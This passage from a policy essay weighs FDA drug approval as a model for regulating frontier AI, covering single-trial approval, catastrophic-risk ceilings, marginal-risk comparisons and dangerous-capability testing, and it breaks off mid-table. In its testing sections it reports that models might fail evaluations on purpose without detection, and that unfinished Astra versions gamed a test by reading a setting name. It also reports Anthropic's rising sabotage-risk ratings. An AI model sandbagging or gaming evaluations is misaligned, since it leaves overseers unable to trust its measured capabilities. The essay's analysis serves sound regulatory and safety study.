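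FDA approved thalidomide for myeloma, although a simple count of good and bad events would have required rejecting it, because untreated myeloma kills and the existing drugs usually stopped working after a time. The risks could also be reduced. Doctors could watch for clots and prescribe blood thinners to prevent them, and the manufacturer could prevent birth defects by supplying the drug only through a restricted program that required pregnancy tests and contraception. These reasons would not have justified selling the drug, with the same risks, as a sleeping pill.

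FDA lists other findings that can help justify approving a dangerous drug. A lower dose may keep most of the benefit, or the company may be able to identify a smaller group of patients for whom the drug is worth the risk. Patients may also be able to tell early whether the drug is helping, and stop if it isn't. FDA may still refuse a drug that some patients would choose to take, because it judges the effect on all the intended patients together.

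The FDA sometimes considers risks to people who were never supposed to take the drug. For opioid painkillers, these include misuse, addiction and accidental exposure. This is probably the closest drug approval comes to the main worry about frontier models, whose worst harms would fall mostly on people who had never used them.

### One trial or two

The statutory definition of substantial evidence uses the plural "investigations", and FDA usually required two successful trials. Since 1997, the law has also allowed FDA to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence, and relying on one trial became normal in some fields. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* quotes a cancer drug developer who has not run two trials for an approval since the 1990s.

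In February 2026, FDA commissioner Martin Makary and Vinay Prasad, the head of its biologics center, announced that one trial would be the default for all new drugs. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) conceded that two trials protect much better against luck. If companies tested 10,000 inert substances, about 250 would appear to work in one trial, but only about six in two (0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625). They argued that companies no longer test substances so blindly, because researchers usually know how a drug is supposed to act and can check whether it changes the relevant measurements in the body. Evidence to confirm the trial's result could come from this sort of research, animals, related drugs, patient records, or a second trial.

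The strength of this argument depends on how many of the drugs that companies test actually work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, 100 of them work, and a working drug passes a trial 90% of the time. After one trial, 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones have passed, so about one in five of the drugs that passed is useless. After two trials, 81 working drugs and probably no more than one useless drug remain. If 500 of the 1,000 drugs work, one trial passes 450 of them and only about 12 useless ones, and a second trial would reject 45 working drugs to remove those 12. Prasad and Makary are therefore assuming that laboratory research has become good at selecting drugs that work.

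Prasad and Makary also note that a second trial does not help if both trials have the same flaw, such as comparing the drug with a treatment that doctors no longer use. They expect FDA's reviewers to examine one trial more carefully than they could examine two. But their calculation covers only whether a drug works. A second trial of the same size also doubles the number of patients in whom a side effect can appear, and the article does not estimate what FDA would lose by giving up those extra patients. It does mention a parallel effort to collect better data after approval.

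The FDA can still ask for two trials under the new policy, for example if a drug has a "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific mechanism of action", a description that also fits general-purpose AI models well.

Makary and Prasad made this change in a journal article, without formal guidance or rulemaking, according to Skadden's *FDA Leadership Upheaval* (2026). Al-Faruque's *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026) reported that former senior FDA officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy. Richard Pazdur, who briefly ran FDA's drug center in late 2025, said he had been told to put his name to it, according to BioSpace's *'Just Agree to It'*. The health department replied that Pazdur had been indecisive and that FDA "needed urgent reform".

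In June 2026, FDA followed up with a revised draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, which explains how a company can rely on one trial. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the draft broadens the circumstances in which one trial would be enough. Goodwin's *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) notes that it also clarifies when the company needs confirmatory evidence. FDA took comments until 22 September.

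By then, Makary and Prasad had left their posts. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reported on 1 December that Brenner would take over from Kyle Diamantas, who had led the agency temporarily since May. Congress did not change the definition of substantial evidence during these changes in leadership. The statute leaves so much to judgment that a few officials could halve the usual number of trials and their successors could reverse the change. An AI law that required "adequate evidence of safety" would leave its regulator at least as much freedom.

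FDA made several other changes in the same period, mostly to get drugs to patients sooner:

- In 2025 it began offering vouchers for very fast reviews of drugs that serve national health priorities. Skadden warned that a new commissioner might redefine or end the program.
- In February 2026 it proposed a "plausible mechanism" framework for treatments tailored to individual patients, described in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026). Such treatments may have too few patients for an ordinary trial.
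- In June it announced measures to speed up the first human trials. FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) estimates that companies could save 6 to 12 months by submitting only the manufacturing data needed at that stage.
- In October it published a plan for reviewing drugs for rare diseases. An analyst quoted by Jensen (2026), in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*, thought investors would have to do less guessing about approvals.

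### Accelerated approval

A trial that measures whether patients live longer can take many years. Since 1992, FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that should predict a benefit to patients, such as whether a tumor shrinks. The company then has to confirm the benefit in a further trial. FDA approved thalidomide for myeloma this way, after a trial had shown that the cancer responded but not that patients lived longer.

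A surrogate can correctly predict that a drug will help patients live longer. FDA approved the leukemia drug imatinib in 2001 because it improved patients' blood counts, and Prasad and Makary cite national statistics showing that deaths from the disease fell as doctors adopted the drug. But a treatment can shrink tumors without prolonging life, and FDA may not find out for years. Once a drug is on sale, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might not get it. Since the end of 2022, the law has allowed FDA to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

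*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* follows 52 cancer drugs that FDA gave accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. FDA had converted 33 to ordinary approval, 11 were off the market, and the other eight were still waiting for a decision. Only two of the withdrawals were for safety reasons. But 36 of the 52 drugs needed a later safety action, usually a new warning on the label, and for half of those the first one came within 2.2 years.

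### What turns up after approval

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) examined all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010 and found that 32% had a significant safety event after approval. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports 123 such events over a median of 11.7 years: 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label), 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. One reason is the size of the trials. Most trials behind FDA approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, the researchers told The Hospitalist.

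FDA withdrew very few of these drugs, and a new warning often means that doctors can go on using a drug more safely, so the figure doesn't show that FDA should have rejected a third of them. But the count includes only harms that someone noticed and FDA acted on. It might leave out a drug that slightly raised the risk of heart attacks.

Since trials leave so much undiscovered, FDA often requires companies to run further studies after approval. Of 110 drugs and biological products approved from 2009 to 2012, 97 had at least one such requirement, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. Companies have been slow to finish these studies. *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks* (Moore and Furberg, 2014) examined the 20 drugs that FDA approved in 2008, which together came with 85 commitments to follow-up studies. By 2013, companies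 had fulfilled 26 of them and submitted another eight for review. Five of the 20 drugs had by then received a new or stronger boxed warning.

In a more recent and much more encouraging study, Maximilian Siebert and colleagues found that companies had completed 76 of 88 required or promised trials for drugs approved from 2016 to 2023, according to *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (Al-Faruque, 2026). This may reflect real improvement, but the two studies probably counted different things. Siebert's team found such trials for only 59 of 370 drugs, a far smaller share than the 97 of 110 a few years earlier, so they must have left out many kinds of follow-up. They also found that companies published results for 94% of completed effectiveness trials but only 75% of completed safety trials.

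Even a reliable follow-up system would be of little use for AI if its studies took as long as drug studies do. A late drug study can still protect patients, but developers replace frontier models within months, so a five-year study would describe a model that hardly anyone still used.

### Too slow or too lax

Some critics think the FDA demands too much evidence. Prasad and Makary put the cost of a single pivotal trial, the kind that supports approval, at $30 million to $150 million, and the average time to bring a drug to market at well over seven years. If a drug would save 5,000 lives a year, then 5,000 people die for each year that further testing delays it. These deaths attract little attention because nobody can identify the patients who would have survived, whereas an official who approves a dangerous drug may have to explain the decision to Congress. This plausibly makes regulators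 too cautious.

Other critics think FDA already accepts too little evidence. Moore and Furberg provide some of the best evidence for both complaints. In their sample, drugs that received an expedited review took a median of 5.1 years to develop, compared with 7.5 years for the rest. But companies had tested the expedited drugs for effectiveness in a median of only 104 patients, compared with 580 for the others. By the rule of three, a side effect that appeared in none of 104 patients could still affect almost 3% of people who take the drug, compared with about 0.5% if it appeared in none of 580.

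Downing and colleagues also found more safety events among drugs that received accelerated approval and among those that the FDA approved close to its decision deadline. The second finding suggests that reviewers make worse decisions under time pressure. Yet drugs that the FDA reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the others, perhaps because drugs with few problems were quicker to review. Either way, this gives little support to the idea that a slow review makes a drug safer. It is a reason to judge an approval system by the evidence it requires rather than by how long it takes.

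The two complaints are compatible because they are often about different drugs. Two more years of trials are hard to justify for a drug like imatinib, which has a large effect on a fatal disease. They are much easier to justify for a pill that slightly lowers cholesterol in millions of healthy people, where even a rare side effect could outweigh the benefit. The case for approving a drug on thin evidence depends on someone completing the follow-up studies and acting on the results, which is doubtful given FDA's record on the drugs it approved in 2008.

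## Weighing benefit against risk when the uses are not fixed

FDA could approve thalidomide for myeloma because it knew who would take the drug, what the disease would do to them without it, and how often the drug caused blood clots. The developer of a general-purpose model can't give a regulator anything comparable. Critics of the drug comparison can turn this into a short argument:

1. A risk-benefit judgment needs a stated use and a stated group of people.
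2. A general-purpose model has neither.
3. Therefore nobody can make a risk-benefit judgment about a general-purpose model.

Drug law gives reasons to doubt the first premise, and the second is only partly true. If both were fully true, a regulator who wanted to copy FDA would have to leave out the central judgment in drug approval, which is whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

### The conditions behind drug approval

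Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, give a much fuller account of why the drug model might not transfer. They start with the conditions that make drug approval workable:

- Regulators can identify the thing they regulate. For drugs it is a molecule, which a company has to register with FDA before testing it on people.
- They know which companies are developing drugs, partly because a company has to come forward to claim a patent.
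- They know most of what can go wrong and how to measure it. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so reviewers look for liver damage and have standard tests and statistics for it.
- They can see whether a company has run a trial, because hospitals, funding bodies and outside statisticians take part.
- Companies can rarely develop and sell a medicine in secret. Insurers, for one, pay only for drugs on their lists.
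- The industry is small enough to watch, and doctors and other health professionals enforce many of the standards themselves.

Frontier AI doesn't clearly meet all of these conditions. One difficulty is deciding what needs approval. Critics have faulted existing legal definitions of risky models as both too broad and too narrow. The definition also affects what regulators can learn later. The FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. If two companies build products on one model with different filters and tools, regulators can learn less about one product from an accident with the other.

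A review at release may also come too late. A drug that fails its trials goes unused, and few people would want to steal it. But someone can steal or imitate a dangerous model before its developer releases it, so Carpenter and Ezell ask whether developers should need approval for a large training run, or even to operate a big datacenter. A rule that applied only at release would also not cover models that developers use only internally. In August 2026, Anthropic was making heavy internal use of "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and which the company had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

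Customers also alter models after release, and a regulator would have to decide which alterations create a new product and who should apply for approval. The company that deploys a model knows more about its use but often lacks the expertise and inside information to test it, while the original developer has both but doesn't know what its customers will do.

Unknown kinds of harm are a deeper problem. The economist Frank Knight described a form of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but can't assign them probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell think AI may be worse, because nobody may have imagined some of its harms yet. People tend to assume that nothing will be worse than the worst thing that has already happened. Before the 2008 financial crisis, stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Red-teaming has the same weakness, since testers mostly try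 what they can think of. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that being able to imagine the end of the world does not by itself justify the strictest possible rule.

Finally, a drug's side effects usually affect only the patient, but a model released in one country can harm people in another, so strict national rules achieve less if other countries are lax. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that international agreement matters far more for AI than for medicines. They don't assume that countries will compete to have the weakest rules, since European drug regulation used to be less strict than American regulation and Europe tightened its rules.

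Many of these doubts are about enforcement and apply to almost any rule for frontier models, including a ban. Carpenter and Ezell contrast AI oversight with banking, where US government agencies employed over 60,000 examiners in 2022. Some enforcement problems look manageable, because frontier training takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it can often tell when it is happening. The doubt about unknown harms bears most directly on weighing benefits against risks. Carpenter and Ezell consider it one of the greatest obstacles to an FDA for AI, but not a permanent one. The US drug law of 1906 let the government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but not block them beforehand. The government gained that power three decades later, after pharmacology and statistics had improved. But regulators learned partly from disasters, and the worst AI disasters might leave no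 opportunity to apply the lessons.

### Uses and victims outside the label

The FDA decides what companies may sell and claim, but it does not tell doctors how to practice medicine, so off-label prescribing is legal. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) estimated that about a fifth of prescriptions for common drugs from US doctors' offices in 2001 were off-label, and that nearly three quarters of those had little or no scientific support.

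Off-label use can cause serious harm. The FDA had approved the diet drugs fenfluramine and phentermine separately, for short-term use. Doctors prescribed them together, often for months, and fenfluramine left the market in 1997 after reports of damaged heart valves. But the risk depends more on the strength of the evidence for a use than on whether the use is approved. Eguale and colleagues (2016) followed about 46,000 adults in Quebec and found that side effects were 44% more frequent with off-label prescriptions than with approved ones. Where strong evidence supported the off-label use, the rate was about the same as for approved uses.

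FDA weighs a drug's benefit against its risk for one use, but once the drug is on the market, patients will take it for others. This is tolerable for two reasons, neither of which carries over well to AI. First, a doctor who has examined the patient, and who can be sued, decides whether to prescribe the drug. Second, much of what the trials found still applies, because a drug that damages the liver will do so whether the patient takes it for epilepsy or for migraine. Most people use a general-purpose model without any such professional involved, and a test of how well it drafts contracts provides almost no evidence about whether it would help someone make a poison.

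Opioid painkillers are a harder case for the first premise because many of the people they harm were never patients. FDA asked the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine for advice, and their report, *Pain Management and the Opioid Epidemic* (2017), recommended that FDA consider the effects on patients, their households and communities, people who get the pills without a prescription, and people who move on to heroin. It also recommended that FDA consider how a new product would affect the legal and illegal markets for other opioids.

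The painkiller Opana ER shows why. Its maker introduced a version that was harder to crush and snort, and some users began to inject it instead. Shared needles then contributed to an HIV outbreak of about 200 cases in rural Indiana. In June 2017, a month before the National Academies published their report, FDA asked the company to stop selling the drug. It still relieved pain in patients who took it as directed, but FDA was concerned that its benefits might no longer outweigh its risks.

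FDA can therefore weigh harms to people outside the stated population. It could do so with opioids because the harms were familiar and someone was counting them, and it acted on Opana ER only after they had occurred. This suggests a weaker and more plausible first premise, that a risk-benefit judgment requires knowing which harms are large enough to decide the result and roughly how likely they are.

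The second premise also needs qualifying. A developer can't list all the uses of a new model, but it can study how people used the previous one and estimate what ordinary use is worth. Even a precise estimate may not tell a regulator whether the model does more good than harm, because a rare accident could outweigh the benefits. Suppose people send a model a billion requests a month, and each answer is worth ten cents to them, or $100 million a month. One accident that cost $10 billion would cancel more than eight years of these benefits. For the benefits to exceed the harm, such accidents would have to occur less than once in 100 billion requests, and by the rule of three it would take 300 billion requests without an accident to show that.

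### A ceiling on catastrophic risk

A regulator could deal with the rare disasters separately, by setting a limit on a few catastrophic risks and leaving customers to decide whether the model is worth paying for. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) calls a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, takes roughly this approach. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) asked governments to require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, engage outside evaluators, and disclose the results.

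An evaluator can avoid listing every use by starting from a harm, such as a biological attack, and asking how a model could contribute to it. Leaving customers to judge the benefits is more reasonable for AI than for medicine. A patient whose headache goes away can't tell whether the pill did it, which is a good reason to require proof that drugs work, but a programmer can usually tell whether a model's code runs. Customers are worse judges of medical or legal advice, though they can often check an answer or ask a professional.

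A regulator would still have to decide how high to set the ceiling and how to tell whether a model was under it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reviews Anthropic's August 2026 estimates for new biological or chemical weapons much worse than COVID-19. Anthropic put the chance that a given well-resourced group would try to develop one at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone would then use the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The overall estimates he reports, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, would fit about ten such groups.

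The highest of these estimates is 400 times the lowest, and Mowshowitz thinks even the highest is too low, given the history of accidental releases. If a regulator set a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 per decade, the same evidence could put the risk far above or far below it. These figures also cover the whole danger. A single model would contribute only part of it, and that part is even harder to estimate.

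Benefits matter again when someone has to decide how high to set the risk ceiling. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) considered extending the company's strongest filters to every use that might help a well-resourced group create a new weapon. It noted that this could seriously hold back useful research in the life sciences, and that any way of making the risk very low might harm society more than the reduction in risk would justify. This is a risk-benefit judgment about a fairly definite use, and according to the original argument nobody could make judgments of that kind.

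Under a ceiling on catastrophic risk, the developer and its customers receive most of the benefits, while everyone shares the remaining risk. Customers have little reason to consider that risk when they choose a model, since most of the harm would fall on other people. The ceiling also doesn't cover smaller harms, so someone who loses their savings to a scam that a model helped write would have to rely on the police and the courts. If the ceiling applies to each developer separately, ten developers who stay just below it could together create nearly ten times the permitted risk.

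### Comparison with what is already on the market

Evaluators can judge only a new model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists, instead of estimating the total risk. In its February report, Anthropic assesses the marginal risk of its systems relative to those of other developers. It also assesses absolute risk, meaning the risk that would exist if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

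The case for judging marginal risk is strong when a new product would replace an old one. If a dangerous model is already available to everyone, blocking an equally dangerous one protects hardly anybody, and blocking a slightly safer one may keep people using the more dangerous one.

Medical devices have worked this way in the United States since 1976. Devices in Class III, the riskiest and most innovative, generally need full approval, supported by clinical evidence, before they go on sale (Carpenter, 2024, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*). For most other devices that the FDA reviews, the company must show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on the market. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology is different, that technology must raise no new kinds of safety question, and the company must have data showing that the device is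 as safe and effective as the older one. The older device may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older one.

The ASR XL, a metal hip implant, reached American patients without a clinical trial because FDA cleared it as equivalent to earlier devices. Its maker recalled it in 2010, after British records showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the implant's chain of equivalence back through more than five decades of devices, including some that surgeons had abandoned because they failed too often. In 2011, the Institute of Medicine concluded that FDA should replace the process, because a finding of equivalence does not establish that a device is safe.

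The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) has a similar shortcut. Developers who sign it can do less work, for example by skipping an independent evaluation, if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. They must show that the new model creates no materially different dangers, scores no higher on quick tests of the relevant abilities, and has no design change likely to increase the risk. The reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment, unless it was on the market before the code came out. This makes long chains of comparison less likely than they are for hip implants.

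When each model is compared only with the one before it, small increases in risk can compound over many releases. If a regulator clears every model that seems about as risky as its predecessor, and each is in fact 20% riskier, the risk after ten releases is 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 times what it was at the start. This can happen even if every developer is honest, because tests can easily miss a 20% increase. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, testers who gave both models the same number of requests would need to see roughly 430 harmful failures from the old model and 520 from the new one. Comparing the tenth new model directly with the original would require far fewer failures, about three from the original and seventeen from the new model.

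Comparing every model with one fixed reference would therefore expose most of the drift. But a much more capable model might never pass, however useful it was. The regulator would then have to decide whether its benefits justified the extra risk, which is the question the comparison was supposed to avoid.

A comparison can also mislead if different people have access to the two models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model, which was then Mythos Preview and was available only to selected partners. An equally capable model on general sale could be much riskier, so the comparison is better evidence of what Opus 4.8 can do than of how much harm its release could cause. Comparisons with open-weight models can mislead too, because once a developer has published a dangerous model,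 every later model looks less harmful by comparison.

Anthropic's ratings of the risk from misaligned models, those that act against their developers' intentions, rose in 2026. In February the company called the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". It judged the risk from Mythos Preview to be very low, but higher than for previous models. In August it raised the rating to low, and it gave Claude Fable 5.1 the same rating. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company attributed the August change to uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, and thought its existing arguments would probably still have supported "very low". Outsiders can see the rise because Anthropic rates the level of risk as well as comparing models. But the ratings aren't numerical, so they can't tell whether the risk grew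 by 20% or tenfold.

Judging a model by its marginal risk helps developers whose rivals have already released something dangerous. The public bears the combined increase in risk and may have trouble holding anyone responsible, since each developer can truthfully say that its own model added little.

### Arguing that the benefits are worth it

A developer can also state the benefits and argue that they outweigh the risks, which is closer to what FDA reviewers do. Anthropic included a section on benefits in its February report and concluded that its development and release of AI so far pass "a societal cost-benefit test". Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August keeps the section. According to Benzinga, the company still thought it passed the test but acknowledged that this could change as its systems became more capable.

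Most of the benefits in these reports come from Anthropic being at the frontier rather than from any particular model. In February the company argued that a leading developer can direct AI toward especially useful work, make safety practices practical enough for others to copy, and inform governments with more credibility than an outsider. Its examples include discounts of 70% to 75% for nonprofits, published methods for making models safer, and support for a California law on frontier AI. The August list, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, adds the delayed release of Mythos Preview and the company's refusal to relax its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

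A drug company could not get a blood pressure pill approved by pointing out that it ran clean factories and gave hospitals a discount. Anthropic's argument for counting its own conduct as a benefit makes more sense if less careful companies would lead the field if it held back, because its conduct could then be a large part of what the world gains from its success. But any developer that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can make the same argument, and if several do, each has a reason to speed up.

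The February report acknowledges part of this problem. It says that Anthropic may be helping others, who may not adopt its safeguards, to build powerful models sooner, because they can train on its models' outputs, learn from its ideas, or attract investment after its commercial success. The report gives reasons why faster progress might increase the danger, such as less time for research and regulation, or reduce it, such as preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian states. It doesn't decide between them, and treats acceleration as a meaningful caveat to its conclusion that the risks are low.

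The benefits argument relies heavily on that conclusion. If the risks are low, a rough account of the benefits might be enough, but Anthropic wrote that its argument might have to rely more on the benefits section if the risks rose. Outsiders have questioned the risk assessments. METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates research. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined part of the August report under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, although the company removed nothing.

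Safeguards can also be weaker than the people weighing benefit against risk believe. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering that Anthropic disclosed in August. According to Mowshowitz, the filters were off because the conversations had been labeled as internal. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse, but the gap was probably open when it made its February assessment, and the February report counted the filters among its protections.

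Mowshowitz sees both sides of the cost-benefit argument but objects that Anthropic cannot be objective about it. Drug companies aren't objective about their products either, but they only submit the case for approval, and the FDA decides. Anthropic's benefits section would be reasonable to submit to an independent reviewer, but at present the company both makes the argument and accepts it.

The benefits and risks also fall on different people. A myeloma patient who takes thalidomide faces most of its dangers and gets the benefit if it works. Anthropic's shareholders and customers would receive much of the gain from a new model, while a catastrophe could kill people who had never used it. The company warns investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to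 humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Investors can decline to buy the shares, but other people have no similar way to avoid the risk.

Better evidence of benefit is possible when a claim names the users and the task. Anthropic (2026) writes in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* that the World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, a task that used to take up to a full day. A regulator could check this and ask whether an older, less dangerous model would have done as well. Anthropic also reports that security teams using Claude found more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. To judge the benefit, a regulator would also need to know how many of the flaws were fixed and how many the previous model would have found.

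A developer could build a risk-benefit case from claims like these if it also limited who could use the model. When Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected organizations, it had a known group of users, many of them looking for flaws in their own software, and could have compared their results with those from an earlier model. Limiting release in this way is close to specifying an indication in drug law, meaning the use for which a drug is approved, but a risk-benefit case for that group would not justify releasing the same model to everyone.

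## Testing what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold

A limit on catastrophic risk works only if someone can tell whether a model could help cause a catastrophe and how hard it would be for a user to get that help. Developers test these separately. In a capability evaluation, testers try to get the model's best performance on a dangerous task, often with its safeguards switched off. They then test the safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and account checks meant to keep people from using the model's dangerous abilities.

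### What a failed test shows

Breaking into a well-protected computer shows that a model has the ability, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers wrote poor instructions, supplied the wrong tools or stopped too early. Before OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it had the model look for unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and exploit them, without expert guidance. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so testers who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure.

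OpenAI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on what Astra can do. Better prompts, further training, longer runs or different supporting software might all reveal greater capabilities. A model could also fail tests on purpose, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect this in Astra.

Refusals are a more ordinary reason that a test can fail to show what a model can do. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 questions about the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra answered 63% correctly, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level, but it declined to answer many of the questions fully. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, that added 16 correct answers and raised the score to 90%, above the warning level.

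To avoid this problem, OpenAI runs some tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it has trained to answer instead of refusing. This rules out refusal as the explanation for a failure, but not other explanations. In a test of identifying which of several similar proteins would bind to a target, both Astra and a helpful-only model scored zero, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. It seems unlikely that the more capable model knew less about proteins, so the zero may have more to do with the test, or with how Astra approached it. OpenAI is retiring the test, partly because some unfinished versions of the model had worked out how many answers were correct from the name of a setting in the test environment.

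Someone has to read the record of a model's successes too, because a model can complete a task without showing the ability the task was meant to test. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it remembered. It took control of the program, but this was weaker evidence that it could work out an attack itself. OpenAI thinks such memories may have inflated the score.

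### The "cannot rule out" rule

A developer that waits for proof that a model has a dangerous ability may act too late. OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, sets High and Critical levels for several kinds of danger. The company takes precautions when it can no longer rule out that a model has reached one of these levels.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems (ones with extra protections against intruders) and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish when given only the goal.

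On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of internal test results and expert opinion. Although OpenAI had not shown that Astra met either condition, it paused internal work with Astra that fell short of new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training.

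By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to say directly that it believed Astra met the Critical threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Because Astra might have remembered the flaws in ExploitBench, OpenAI had built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

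OpenAI's experts had also asked Astra to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas, and Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the version it attacked turned out to lack some of the protections in the official release that people use. OpenAI asked it to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

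In August OpenAI inferred from good test scores that Astra might be able to do such things, and by September it had watched Astra do them. The evidence still falls somewhat short of the wording of the threshold, which refers to "many" critical systems. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. On their own, these results would have suggested that the model was not yet Critical. OpenAI was right to give more weight to the successes it had seen itself, because browsers and operating systems are among the most carefully defended software, and a model that can break into them can probably break into much else.

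The rule is harder to apply when the tests come out negative. In biology, a model is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process without people. OpenAI gave Astra four tests of related skills, such as predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. Astra scored below the warning level on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it did not have to treat the model as Critical. On the test where Astra came closest to the warning level, it scored 0.528 against a level of 0.600. OpenAI calls the warning levels preliminary and set most of them after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts.

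OpenAI accepted those failures as evidence that the model lacked the ability. It has to accept some failures as evidence, because otherwise it could never rule out an ability, and even a weak model would count as Critical. But the decision then depends on how hard the testers tried, and a developer that barely tries will find it easiest to rule out an ability. A regulator that adopted the rule would need to set a minimum effort, for example by requiring a version of the model that does not refuse requests, the best available tools, several days of running time, and outside testers who can choose their own methods.

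A developer that is too cautious loses time and blocks some requests unnecessarily. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. It still released Astra two days after announcing that the model had reached the Critical level, having decided that the safeguards were good enough.

### Uplift trials

In biology, a person usually has to do the laboratory work, so testers can't watch a model carry out the whole task as they can when it attacks a browser. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). However, it was unclear whether someone with no training could use such answers to get results in the laboratory.

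An uplift trial compares how well people do a task relevant to causing harm when they have a model and when they have only ordinary internet access. It is the closest equivalent in AI testing to a clinical trial that compares a new drug with the existing treatment. Because the comparison group can already search the internet, the trial directly measures marginal risk, meaning the risk the model adds.

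*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. All participants had four hours of training in using AI, then worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

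Participants had five tasks, which together stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were harmless or low-risk. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and let them try as often as they liked. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. As in a good drug trial, the researchers registered their main question in advance, and the people who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

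The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group did.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
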